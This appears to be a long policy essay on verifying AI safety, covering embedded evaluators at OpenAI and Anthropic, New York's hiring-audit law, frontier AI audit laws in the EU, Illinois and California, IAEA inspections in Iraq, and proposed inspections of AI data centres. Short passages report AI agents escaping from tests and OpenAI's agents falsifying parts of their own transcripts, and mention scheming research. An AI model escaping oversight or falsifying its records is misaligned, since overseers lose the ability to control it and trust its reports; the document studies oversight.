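An evaluator with excellent access still can't reassure the public without publishing something. OpenAI and two of its evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, tried out an embedded arrangement from 21 July to 11 August. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story published by CNA, describes the terms. The evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions, though they could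 in some earlier work. They said they expected more transparency next time.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Under what it calls "meta-transparency" rights, Apollo can say how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It can also publish the questions it couldn't answer.

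It may be hard to separate confidential information from unfavourable information. If Apollo finds that a monitor doesn't cover some of OpenAI's tools, the finding embarrasses OpenAI, but the details could also help an attacker. OpenAI could then have both an honest security reason and a selfish reason for the same redaction, and Apollo would have trouble telling which one decided the matter. Apollo's right to describe the effect of the redaction is therefore more valuable than the ban on redacting for bad motives, because it doesn't require proof of motive. OpenAI's protocols also provide for dispute resolution.

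Transluce has a stricter limit, since it can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. Those may be the models outsiders most need to know about, because nobody outside the company can test them.

OpenAI has cited technical infeasibility, security risks and the protection of intellectual property as grounds for withholding information from Apollo itself. Companies also worry that evaluators will take what they learn to a rival, according to CNA. This worry is reasonable because AI companies often recruit auditors. OpenAI's protocols include "cool off periods", a term that usually means a delay before someone can take a job that would create a conflict of interest. During the July pilot, OpenAI accompanied the evaluators on site and had them use OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

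Such precautions can protect secrets without reducing what an evaluator sees. A list of approved employees also protects secrets, but it needs a stronger justification because it limits the evidence available to the evaluator.

### Money, familiarity and independence

On the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, they wrote, AI developers should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should not have other significant business with them, and no payment or reward should depend on its findings.

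Accenture appears to fail the second condition. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced that the two companies were forming a joint business group, with a practice dedicated to Claude and Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. If Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe, the report could damage a product that Accenture, its parent company, helps other businesses adopt. An honest evaluator might not change a finding for that reason, but might describe it more gently or take longer to accept it.

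Anthropic says it chose Accenture because Accenture knows how businesses use AI. Anthropic also expects developers to work with several evaluators at once, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal is not exclusive. A second evaluator would be a useful check if it examined the same question as the first, but if each gets a different question, as at OpenAI, nobody is in a position to contradict a lenient finding.

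The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of another offer gives it a reason to stay on good terms with potential buyers.

METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have still questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Personal ties are harder to remove than payments, since much of the relevant expertise belongs to a small group of people who have worked together.

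Evaluators can also grow more familiar with a company as they work there. Apollo had already helped OpenAI stress-test training methods meant to prevent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. That experience should help Apollo's team find its way around OpenAI, but the team may now have to judge methods it has already tested, alongside people it knows. Krell notes that large banks also have resident examiners, but in larger teams whose members rotate. A developer that hosts the same six people year after year would lack that protection.

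Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much of what evaluators examine. It reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the evaluators' teams. Approval may be necessary for security, but it would also let a company keep out its most persistent critics.

Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because, it says, the work is important and urgent. It accepts that in the long term the money "should come from pooled or government sources". With a pooled fund, evaluators would no longer depend on one company for their income, but they would still need that company's permission to enter its building unless a law gave them the right.

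## Audits required by law, from New York's hiring rule to frontier AI

A law can make a company accept an audit it would rather avoid. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use software to screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion to have the software checked for bias and publish the results. The European Union, Illinois and California have since passed laws on checking frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Those laws are too new to have much of a record, so the hiring law is better evidence of what can go wrong when audits are compulsory.

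### Who has to commission a bias audit

Local Law 144 makes the employer responsible for the audit, even if another company built the hiring tool. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the employer must get an independent audit every year, post it publicly and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor can't have helped build or sell the tool, but the employer can choose and pay the auditor.

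In practice, the employer also decides whether the law applies to it. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) notes that the legal definition of a covered tool starts with any computational process that comes from machine learning, statistics or data analytics. But the tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other evidence.

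Whether New York's hiring law applies to software that scores applicants from 0 to 100 depends on how a recruiter uses the score. If she treats it as one factor among several, and no more important than work experience, the law doesn't apply. If she only opens applications that score above 80, it probably does. Outsiders can't see how she uses the score.

An employer that decides its tool falls outside the law doesn't have to tell anyone. It may be wrong in good faith if a manager believes that recruiters weigh everything when the recruiters, short of time, follow the score. A dishonest employer could call the score a minor factor when it knows otherwise.

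### The impact ratio

The auditor's main calculation is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

The auditor calculates the impact ratio for each sex, for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of the two. If the employer selects 60 of 200 applicants in one group and 90 of 200 in another, the rates are 0.30 and 0.45, and the first group's ratio is 0.30 / 0.45 = 0.67. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer with a poor ratio can publish it and keep using the tool.

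If the data omit 50 rejected applicants from the first group, the employer appears to have selected 60 of 150, a rate of 0.40, and the ratio rises to 0.40 / 0.45 = 0.89. The auditor's arithmetic is correct, but the missing data make the finding misleading. Omitting 34 rejected applicants would be enough to lift the ratio above 0.8.

The size of the error depends on who is missing. If the 50 had been missing at random, about 15 of them would have been people the employer selected, and the selection rate would have stayed near 0.30.

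This could easily happen by accident. Many people in the first group may have applied through an old website, and the company may have deleted the rejected applications when it replaced the site. An employer could also leave out a hiring round because it would look bad, and the published ratio would be the same whether the omission was accidental or deliberate.

The law does require some disclosure. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that employers may exclude certain historical data, such as particular periods, if they say so publicly. The city's rules also require a count of the people whose sex or race is unknown. A careful reader could learn of some gaps from these disclosures but couldn't use them to recalculate the ratio. The disclosures also wouldn't reveal the 50 deleted applications if everyone had forgotten them.

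An auditor could find the gap by comparing the employer's data with a separate count of applications, for instance from the job boards where it advertised. But according to the same paper, the rules let the auditor or a standards body decide how to access the tool and what evidence to collect. An auditor could therefore comply with the law without checking whether the data was complete.

Even when the data is complete, the ratio can mislead if a group is small. In a group of ten applicants, selecting three would give the same 0.67 as before and selecting four would give 0.89, so the decision about a single person could change a worrying result into a comfortable one.

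For a tool that scores people without selecting them, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss a difference among the highest scorers. Half of each group might score above the median, which gives a perfect ratio of 1, even though all the highest scores belong to one group. An employer that interviews only the top tenth might then interview nobody from the other group.

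*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) lists data reliability and the range of people covered among the law's difficulties. Both writers work for Eticas.ai, which makes software for these audits, so they have seen the practical problems but also have a product to sell. The required ratios leave out age and disability, so a tool could reject nearly every applicant over 50 and still get an excellent result.

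### Employers that published nothing

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many employers were complying. They had 155 student investigators look up 391 employers, much as a job applicant would, and search for the two things the law requires employers to post. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices about the use of a tool from 13.

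Fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit, but nobody outside those companies knows how many of them use a tool that the law covers. If 5% do, about 20 employers needed an audit, and the 18 posted would be close to full compliance. If half do, about 196 needed one, and compliance would be about 9%. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because a missing audit doesn't show that the employer broke the law.

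Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. That could mean that most tools are fair, or that employers fixed or dropped the bad ones before publishing, which would be a success for the law. It could also mean that employers with poor results decided that the law didn't cover their tools. The published audits don't show which explanation is right, so they are weak evidence about hiring software in general.

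A government agency should be able to do better than students, because it can demand answers. In a December 2025 audit, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli called the city Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective." The audit also found that some of the department's compliance reviews were inaccurate, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

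The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. RiskTemplate reports that the Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found 17 possible violations that the department had missed. The choice of companies therefore can't explain the gap. If all 17 were real, the department had caught one violation in 18, or about 6%, and a larger share if some were not.

The audit also found fault with how the department handled complaints. Better handling would help, but applicants can't complain about software they don't know exists. According to a newsletter from the Comptroller's office, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit, as the law requires.

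The law sets fines of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unaudited use counts as a separate violation, so a year of it could cost an employer more than $500,000. Raising the fines would do little while the city so rarely notices a violation. The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and DCI Consulting reports that the department agreed to adopt most of them.

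### The price of refusing a frontier AI audit

A developer that dislikes the terms of a voluntary test can refuse it or cut it to four days. A law can penalize this, though penalties vary greatly among the newer laws.

| Law | Who has a duty | What the law provides for | Start | Maximum price of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Providers of general-purpose AI models | The European Commission can demand access and evaluate the model | Enforcement since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
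| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | An independent audit every year | Audits from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| California SB 813 | A state agency | Official approval of suitable auditors | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | None: audits are optional |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | A public register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | No penalty for a developer that has no audit |

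The EU figures come from Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, and the Illinois figures from Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million, enough to make refusal a bad decision on financial grounds alone.

The first Illinois fine is no more than Brundage and colleagues expect a single AAL-2 audit to cost. A large developer could afford to skip the audit and pay the fine, but it would also have to explain itself to the Illinois Attorney General and probably to the press. For a company with many business customers, the publicity may deter more than the fine.

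### The European Commission's right to evaluate a model

According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance when the company's written answers aren't enough, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. A panel of independent scientists can prompt a risk investigation by raising an alert.

The access could be much deeper than any outside evaluator has had by agreement. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the detailed rules, lets the European Commission ask for source code, model weights and access to the computers that host the model. It can ask for everything the company's own employees can reach. The company must also ensure that no technical limits seriously hinder this access, so it couldn't comply by giving evaluators the weights through a connection too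 slow to use.

The Commission can also order the company to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. This makes it harder for the company to learn the test questions and fix only those answers.

The Commission chooses the outside experts and must consider whether they have had contracts with the company or any other provider in at least the previous 12 months. By that standard, several groups now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic might not qualify as independent. The company can object to an expert, but the Commission decides. OpenAI, by contrast, often approves the individual members of an evaluator's team.

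These powers have limits. A request for access must state its purpose and a deadline, so the company gets some warning. Each evaluation covers a particular model, so the Commission must first know that the model exists. Evaluators with access to the weights may still lack the skill to find a hidden fault in them, as the auditing games showed.

The public may not learn much from an evaluation either. If the Commission opens proceedings that could end in a fine, it generally can't disclose business secrets from the file. Readers might see less of the evidence behind its conclusion than they do in METR's reports, even though the conclusion would rest on more evidence.

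### Information requests up to December 2026

The European Commission began by asking companies for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, outside testing and how companies monitor their models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

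On 6 November, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which AI agents had escaped from tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the companies had been filing the incident reports the law requires. But she said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

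A company that gives incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine, so it has a reason to check them first. This makes its answers stronger evidence than the representations METR collects, since METR can't fine anyone. But the risk of a fine can't make a company report an incident it hasn't noticed.

By early December, the Commission had announced only requests for information and no Article 92 evaluation. Several campaign groups found this too timid. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they urge EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal of models from the market. They complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

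The groups have a point, since the AI Office can't learn much about whether a company's information is complete by asking that company more questions. But there is also a case for patience, because the law lets the AI Office evaluate a model for compliance only if the written information proves insufficient. An evaluation in the first few months might therefore have been easier to challenge in court.

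A court might also have to decide whether the Act covers the models that caused the trouble. Some lawyers argue that it applies only to models already on the market, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, an official says the Commission won't apply the rules while a company is testing a model, but that they apply once the model gets out of the test and affects the EU market, which the official says happened with Hugging Face.

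The answer matters a lot for that case because most of the agents involved ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could demand the weights of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that was already public, but perhaps not those of the research model. The Commission's reading seems to fit the law's purpose better, since a model can do damage whether or not anyone is selling it. But even under that reading, the rules would start to apply only after something has gone wrong.

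### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois has come closest to requiring regular audits of the companies that build frontier AI. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says that a large developer must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it has complied with the law and whether its internal controls are adequate to keep it compliant. LegiScan's summary of *IL SB0315* (2026) says the law also sets rules on what auditors can access and what they must publish, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that it covers auditors' competence and conflicts of interest.

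The auditor checks the developer largely against standards the developer wrote. Each large developer must publish a safety framework covering certain subjects, including the risks of models that only its own staff use, but it decides most of what it promises on those subjects. The auditor should report a violation if a company promises outside biological testing before every release and skips it once, but not if a company promises only a short internal test and always does it, even though the second company may be more dangerous.

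A developer can also weaken its framework, but it has to publish any important change, with a justification, within 30 days, so the public should at least be able to see the change.

Illinois leaves companies less room than New York does to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a large frontier developer is one that has a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue appears in audited accounts. The number of operations comes from the developer's own records, though outsiders can roughly estimate it for the biggest models.

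Clear thresholds can still miss important companies. A developer with revenue of $450 million would not need an audit, even if its model were well above the computing threshold. New companies can raise billions from investors before they sell much, so the revenue threshold could leave out a serious competitor in its riskiest years.

The Illinois law also gives employees of large developers an anonymous way to report problems inside the company, with monthly updates on the report's status. These reports could do as much as the audit to give a complete picture, because an employee may know about a model or incident that the company never showed the auditor.

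### California's rules for auditors

California's SB 813 regulates AI auditors but does not require developers to hire them. The law tells a state agency to set criteria for approving what it calls independent verification organisations. The Office of Senator McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". The text published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) says nobody has to undergo an audit to develop or sell an AI system in the state.

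A developer might still want an audit because, if somebody sues it over harm from a model, a court can consider whether it had one that met the state's standard, although the audit doesn't settle the case. The developer can pay the auditor normal market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor therefore can't receive a bonus for a clean report, though it may still hope for repeat business.

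AB 1405 will ban unregistered auditors from selling audits of compliance with state law, and will let the public report misconduct by registered ones. According to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors can't look for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit. The final law instead has a more general ban on relationships that could impair an auditor's independence, so an auditor could apparently start negotiating for a job as soon as the audit ends.

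Illinois developers will need auditors from January 2028, when California's approval criteria will only just be due and its register will be a year away. The first frontier developers to face compulsory audits will therefore probably use auditors that neither California scheme has yet vetted.

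## Nuclear inspections in Iraq, before 1991 and in 2002–2003

The new audit laws let outsiders check companies. If countries agreed to limit AI, someone would also have to check governments, and international AI inspection has no track record yet. Proposals for it therefore borrow from nuclear inspection. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, expects both kinds of inspection to face some of the same difficulties, such as protecting secrets and keeping count of equipment that has both peaceful and dangerous uses.

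Iraq is an especially useful nuclear case because people later learned whether the inspectors had been right. In 1990, the IAEA reported no problems while Iraq was secretly working on a bomb. In 2003, it again reported finding nothing. Some governments did not believe the report, but later searches supported it.

### The clean result of November 1990

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which required it not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check its nuclear material. The most sensitive material it declared was highly enriched uranium, the fuel for research reactors at the Tuwaitha centre near Baghdad. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Some of Iraq's uranium was enriched to 93%, which is high enough to use in a weapon without further enrichment.

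According to Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament, the IAEA announced on 27 November 1990 that its inspectors could account for all the material they were responsible for checking. This was true, and Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* reports that after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors found the weapon-usable part of that material untouched. But since about 1981 Iraq had also been running a secret weapons programme that involved many thousands of people and, by some estimates, would have cost an industrialised country more than $10 billion.

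Part of this programme was at Tuwaitha. The declared reactors stood at one end of the site, near the entrance, and a high bank of earth hid much of the rest. Inspectors came twice a year to see the declared facilities, and Iraq could refuse individual inspectors the IAEA proposed. According to Baker, a country with an agreement like Iraq's gets at least 24 hours' notice of a visit and can send officials to accompany the inspectors. Fischer, a former IAEA official, doubts that more curious inspectors would have learned much more, because only a low flight over the site would have shown how much was going on there.

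The inspectors' main method was accounting. For each area of a facility, they checked the operator's figures for nuclear material and calculated

unexplained difference = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

If Iraq had taken declared uranium for a bomb, the closing stock would have been too low. But the secret plants used uranium that was never in these accounts, so every figure could be correct and the difference zero, however much uranium they processed.

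Good accounting may even have encouraged Iraq to build undeclared plants, because a government that expected to be caught at a declared reactor had good reason to work elsewhere. Israel bombed one of the declared reactors in 1981, claiming that Iraq would use it to make plutonium, another bomb material. Fischer thinks inspectors would have noticed any attempt to make a significant amount there.

The IAEA did have one power that might have helped. It could ask for a "special inspection" at an undeclared location if it considered a country's information inadequate. The inspection needed the country's consent, but if the country refused, the IAEA's board could order it to admit the inspectors and could report a further refusal to the UN Security Council. Before the Gulf War, the IAEA had never used this power at an undeclared location.

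The IAEA also didn't know where to look. It later wrote in its bulletin that the press had speculated for years about secret work in Iraq, but that governments held what little real information existed. They were reluctant to share intelligence because this could expose their sources.

Baute (2004), who ran the IAEA's Iraq office, writes in *Timeline Iraq* that governments did not design the checks to find undeclared work because they assumed that countries that had signed the treaty would keep their promises.

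### Stating what size of violation to catch

For declared material, the IAEA states that it aims to detect violations involving a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount a country would need to make one nuclear weapon. Baker gives the thresholds as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting the removal of that amount.

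The IAEA also has a time limit for detecting removals. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes guidance that inspectors should detect a removal within about the time the country would need to turn the material into weapon parts. This usually means an inspection every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material.

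Inspectors can use these goals to work out how much to check. Suppose a store holds 400 containers, each with 1 kg of plutonium. A country that wanted 8 kg could empty eight containers, which a quick check of every container would reveal. It could instead take 100 g from each of 80 containers, which only a precise instrument would detect. One container in five would then be short, so inspectors who precisely measured 11 containers chosen at random would have about a 91% chance of measuring a short one.

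This depends on choosing the right threshold. Critics cited by Baker argue that a country could make a weapon with between an eighth and half of the official amounts. If 4 kg of plutonium were enough in the example, the country would need to take from only 40 containers, and the same sample of 11 would have about a 69% chance of including at least one of them.

Inspectors also have to decide whether to assess each site separately or count the material at all sites together. Iraq held more than 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, but the IAEA set its inspection schedule by the amount at each reactor. Neither reactor had a significant quantity, so two visits a year seemed enough.

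According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, Iraq planned to exploit the gap between inspections by seizing all of this uranium just after the November 1990 visit and having it ready for a weapon by April 1991. The uranium accounts were accurate on the day of the inspection but would soon have been badly out of date. Fischer calls the plan implausible for several reasons, but argues that the IAEA should have counted the uranium together and inspected at least four times a year. These changes would have cut the longest possible delay in noticing the seizure from six months to three, though they might not have exposed the secret plants.

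### How inspectors found the programme

In early 1991, an Iraqi scientist who had defected claimed that Iraq was enriching uranium with electromagnets, a method the United States had abandoned after the Second World War. After Iraq's defeat, the Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear weapons programme and submit to inspections. Inspectors could now go anywhere without notice, copy documents and take samples.

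In its first declaration, in April, Iraq listed only the nuclear material it had declared before the war. In June, Iraqi guards kept inspectors waiting at the front gate of a military camp while lorries took enrichment equipment out of the back. The inspectors photographed the convoy, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In September, Iraq held another team in a car park for four days after the inspectors refused to hand over documents they had found.

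By the end of October, seven inspections had revealed three separate enrichment programmes and work on a weapon design. The head of the UN commission on Iraq's other weapons estimated that Iraq could have had enough material for a bomb within 12 to 18 months, but a group of weapon designers who studied the captured documents later estimated that its first crude weapon had been at least three years away.

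In August 1995, General Hussein Kamel, who had supervised Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq expected him to talk, so it handed over a large collection of documents. The IAEA had had almost unlimited access for four years, but it learned of the plan to seize the declared uranium only after this handover. Another IAEA document records that Iraq had also given the wrong location for its work on centrifuges, the spinning machines used in another method of enrichment. The IAEA had long suspected this.

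Baute maintains that inspectors had uncovered the broad extent of the programme before 1995. That seems fair, since the documents mostly confirmed what the IAEA already believed. But the IAEA learned some of the details only because of a defection, which an inspection agency can't count on.

### What the IAEA changed

One new tool was environmental sampling. Inspectors wipe a cloth over surfaces and test it for tiny particles of nuclear material, which can remain after a country has removed the equipment. Baker reports that samples later taken from three suspected sites in Iran contained uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain.

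The IAEA also gained wider access through the Additional Protocol, whose standard text its board approved in May 1997. A country that accepts it must declare not only its nuclear material but also other buildings on its nuclear sites, certain research, and factories that make equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit these at short notice. Baute believes that with such powers the IAEA would have prevented most of the secret work at Tuwaitha.

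Inspectors can also ask to visit almost anywhere else in the country, but there they must start with environmental samples and can look around only if the samples don't settle the question. If the country says it can't let them in, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them another way, for example at a neighbouring site.

A third change was to use information from outside the inspected country, including satellite images and governments' intelligence. In 1992, samples suggested that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared, and American satellite images showed two disguised buildings that looked like nuclear waste stores. North Korea refused a special inspection, and the IAEA's board reported the country to the Security Council. The refusal strengthened the inspectors' suspicions, although they never saw inside the buildings.

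Another change was the separate conclusion on completeness, known as the broader conclusion, which the IAEA often withholds. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), 63 countries with the Additional Protocol, nearly half of them, were still waiting for it for 2025, about the same share as in 2021. This is frustrating for countries with nothing to hide, but the broader conclusion would mean much less if the IAEA gave it to every country that signed the protocol.

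Baker suggests that an AI agreement could also begin with a limited inspection system, because the strongest nuclear systems all followed weaker ones. The early system would need powers that let governments close gaps quickly, and precedents for using those powers. Precedents matter because powers alone were not enough in Iraq, which built its secret plants when the IAEA could already request special inspections.

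### What still limits the broader conclusion

The IAEA still has no comprehensive way of its own to find secret sites. Baker concludes that tips from national intelligence agencies appear irreplaceable, but governments share them voluntarily and inconsistently. A government may know nothing, or may prefer not to expose an ally. It may also supply false information, so the IAEA has to check the tips.

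The Additional Protocol's record is encouraging, but it has faced few hard tests. As of 2023, Baker had found no major failure and no known case of a country trying to build or run a secret plant for making bomb material while under the protocol. This could mean that the protocol deters cheating, that few countries wanted to cheat, or that a country cheated without the public finding out.

A mistaken broader conclusion could also weaken the checks on declared material. The guidance quoted by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center accepts longer detection times in countries where the IAEA has concluded that there is no undeclared work, on the reasoning that a country without secret plants would need longer to make a weapon. If the conclusion were wrong, inspectors might visit a country with secret plants less often than they should.

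A country can also stop cooperating. After attacks on its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran told the IAEA that normal inspection had become "legally untenable" (IAEA, 2026). Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog says it has been unable to inspect Iranian facilities* (2026) reports that the agency could no longer say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. For some of Iran's declared material, the IAEA could not even draw the narrower conclusion that it remained in peaceful use.

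### The inspections of 2002–2003

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. For nearly four years, the IAEA could make only annual checks of the uranium it had left there under seal, as the Acronym Institute records. It also studied satellite images, but these couldn't show whether anyone had restarted the weapons programme inside a building.

After a new Security Council resolution, inspections resumed on 27 November 2002. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) describes 237 inspections, most of them without warning, at about 148 locations by 17 March 2003. Iraq let inspectors into every place they asked to see, including presidential compounds and private homes. The IAEA also questioned 17 people of its choosing, but only two agreed to speak in private without a tape recorder.

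The inspectors also investigated specific accusations. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which some people suspected were for centrifuges. The IAEA found no evidence that Iraq wanted them for anything except rockets. Several governments had also supplied documents describing a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq, which the IAEA found were forged. It did not treat this as proof that Iraq had never sought uranium, and kept investigating.

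Inspectors couldn't settle some questions by technical means. For example, Iraq said it had moved 32 tonnes of a powerful explosive out of sealed storage to use it for civilian purposes. Inspectors could follow the paperwork and find traces of the explosive at the sites, but they couldn't measure how much of it had already exploded.

On 7 March, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme, but he did not claim to have ruled one out. The agency thought that it needed another two to three months to give credible assurance and that some uncertainty would remain even then.

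Britain and the United States had alleged that Iraq was trying to revive its nuclear programme, as Dawn reported at the time. The inspectors withdrew on 17 March because an invasion was about to begin. In June 2004, Baute wrote that the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, had found nothing to contradict the IAEA. Hymans (2014), reviewing a history of the inspections, writes that inspections and sanctions had reduced the programme "to nothing" in the 1990s, but that the American and British governments did not recognise this until after 2003.

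### Too much trust and too little

Anyone reassured about Iraq as a whole by the 1990 inspection result trusted it too much. The inspectors had checked whether Iraq's declaration was correct, but had hardly any chance of finding out whether it was complete. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of a secret programme should still have thought so after reading the result.

In 2003, sceptical governments made the opposite mistake by giving too little weight to inspections that found nothing. In a hypothetical example, someone is 80% sure that Iraq has revived its nuclear programme, and thinks inspections like these would detect 90% of such programmes and never raise a false alarm. If inspectors find nothing, that person's estimate should fall to about 29%. Even if the person thinks inspections would detect only half of such programmes, the estimate should fall to about 67%.

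The memory of the first mistake probably contributed to the second. Baute complains that critics kept citing the failures of the 1980s to argue that inspections don't work. The IAEA had published its later successes mainly in dry technical reports, and many officials who had followed them had changed jobs by 2002. Policymakers were also hearing from defectors whose stories nobody could check without inspectors in the country.

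There were still good reasons for caution. Iraq had lied to inspectors for years, and the IAEA said its work was unfinished. But a government that wanted stronger evidence could have given the inspectors the extra months they had requested.

The inspections after 1991 are better evidence that inspectors could find a secret programme than those of 2002–2003. After 1991, inspectors with similar powers found a large programme that Iraq was trying to hide. The inspectors in 2003 were right to report no revived programme, but a careless team would also have found nothing, because there was none. The 2002 survey of Iraq's rivers and lakes did show that its instruments could detect small amounts of radioactive material, since it picked up traces from permitted medical use.

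These inspectors had unusually strong powers, which the Security Council first imposed on Iraq after its defeat in war. Baute calls them "dream conditions". Baker expects countries to be less willing to accept burdensome inspections for AI than for nuclear weapons, at least while they see AI as a less urgent danger. The first inspectors of an AI agreement might therefore have access closer to what the IAEA had in 1990 than to what it had in 2003.

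## Proposed inspections of data centres under an international agreement

An AI agreement might limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which developers keep in data centres, so inspectors would probably start there. Wasil and colleagues list what inspectors could check on a visit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how the checks could work even if a government were willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating.

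### From the declaration to the interviews

Each government would first declare its data centres and register every AI chip in them, with its owner and location. Millions of these chips already exist and nobody has tracked them centrally, so even a register compiled in good faith would probably contain mistakes. A government could also leave out a whole site, as Iraq did in its nuclear declarations. Scher and Thiergart doubt that outsiders can tell AI data centres from others in satellite images. They think that outsiders might find a secret site with more than 50,000 chips, but that a government could probably hide a smaller one.

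Inspectors would then visit the declared sites and compare the chips' identifiers with the register. At a large site, they could look for a random sample of the registered chips. This would probably reveal whether many were missing, but it would not reveal unregistered chips. To find those, inspectors would also have to pick racks at random and look up their chips in the register. Some mismatches would be innocent, because technicians replace broken chips and may forget to update the register.

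Inspectors would also look for signs that somebody had altered the chips. The IAEA puts numbered seals on containers of nuclear material to show whether anyone has opened them since the last visit. A seal on a server could do the same, but it wouldn't reveal a change made before the sealing, such as a hidden flaw added at the factory. The host could also run any program on the server without breaking the seal.

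Cameras could show that nobody had removed chips or changed the cables between them, but they can't show what the chips are calculating. The IAEA already uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras around the world, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty.

To check the host's declared work, inspectors would need activity logs to compare it with. A host could alter the logs. It could also hand over false ones without knowing it, since OpenAI's agents managed to falsify parts of their own transcripts. Inspectors would also need to be able to read the logs. The draft treaty points to START I, a nuclear arms treaty under which each side shared nearly all the measurements its missiles transmitted during test flights. Each side also had to supply the equipment to play back the measurements and the information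 needed to interpret them.

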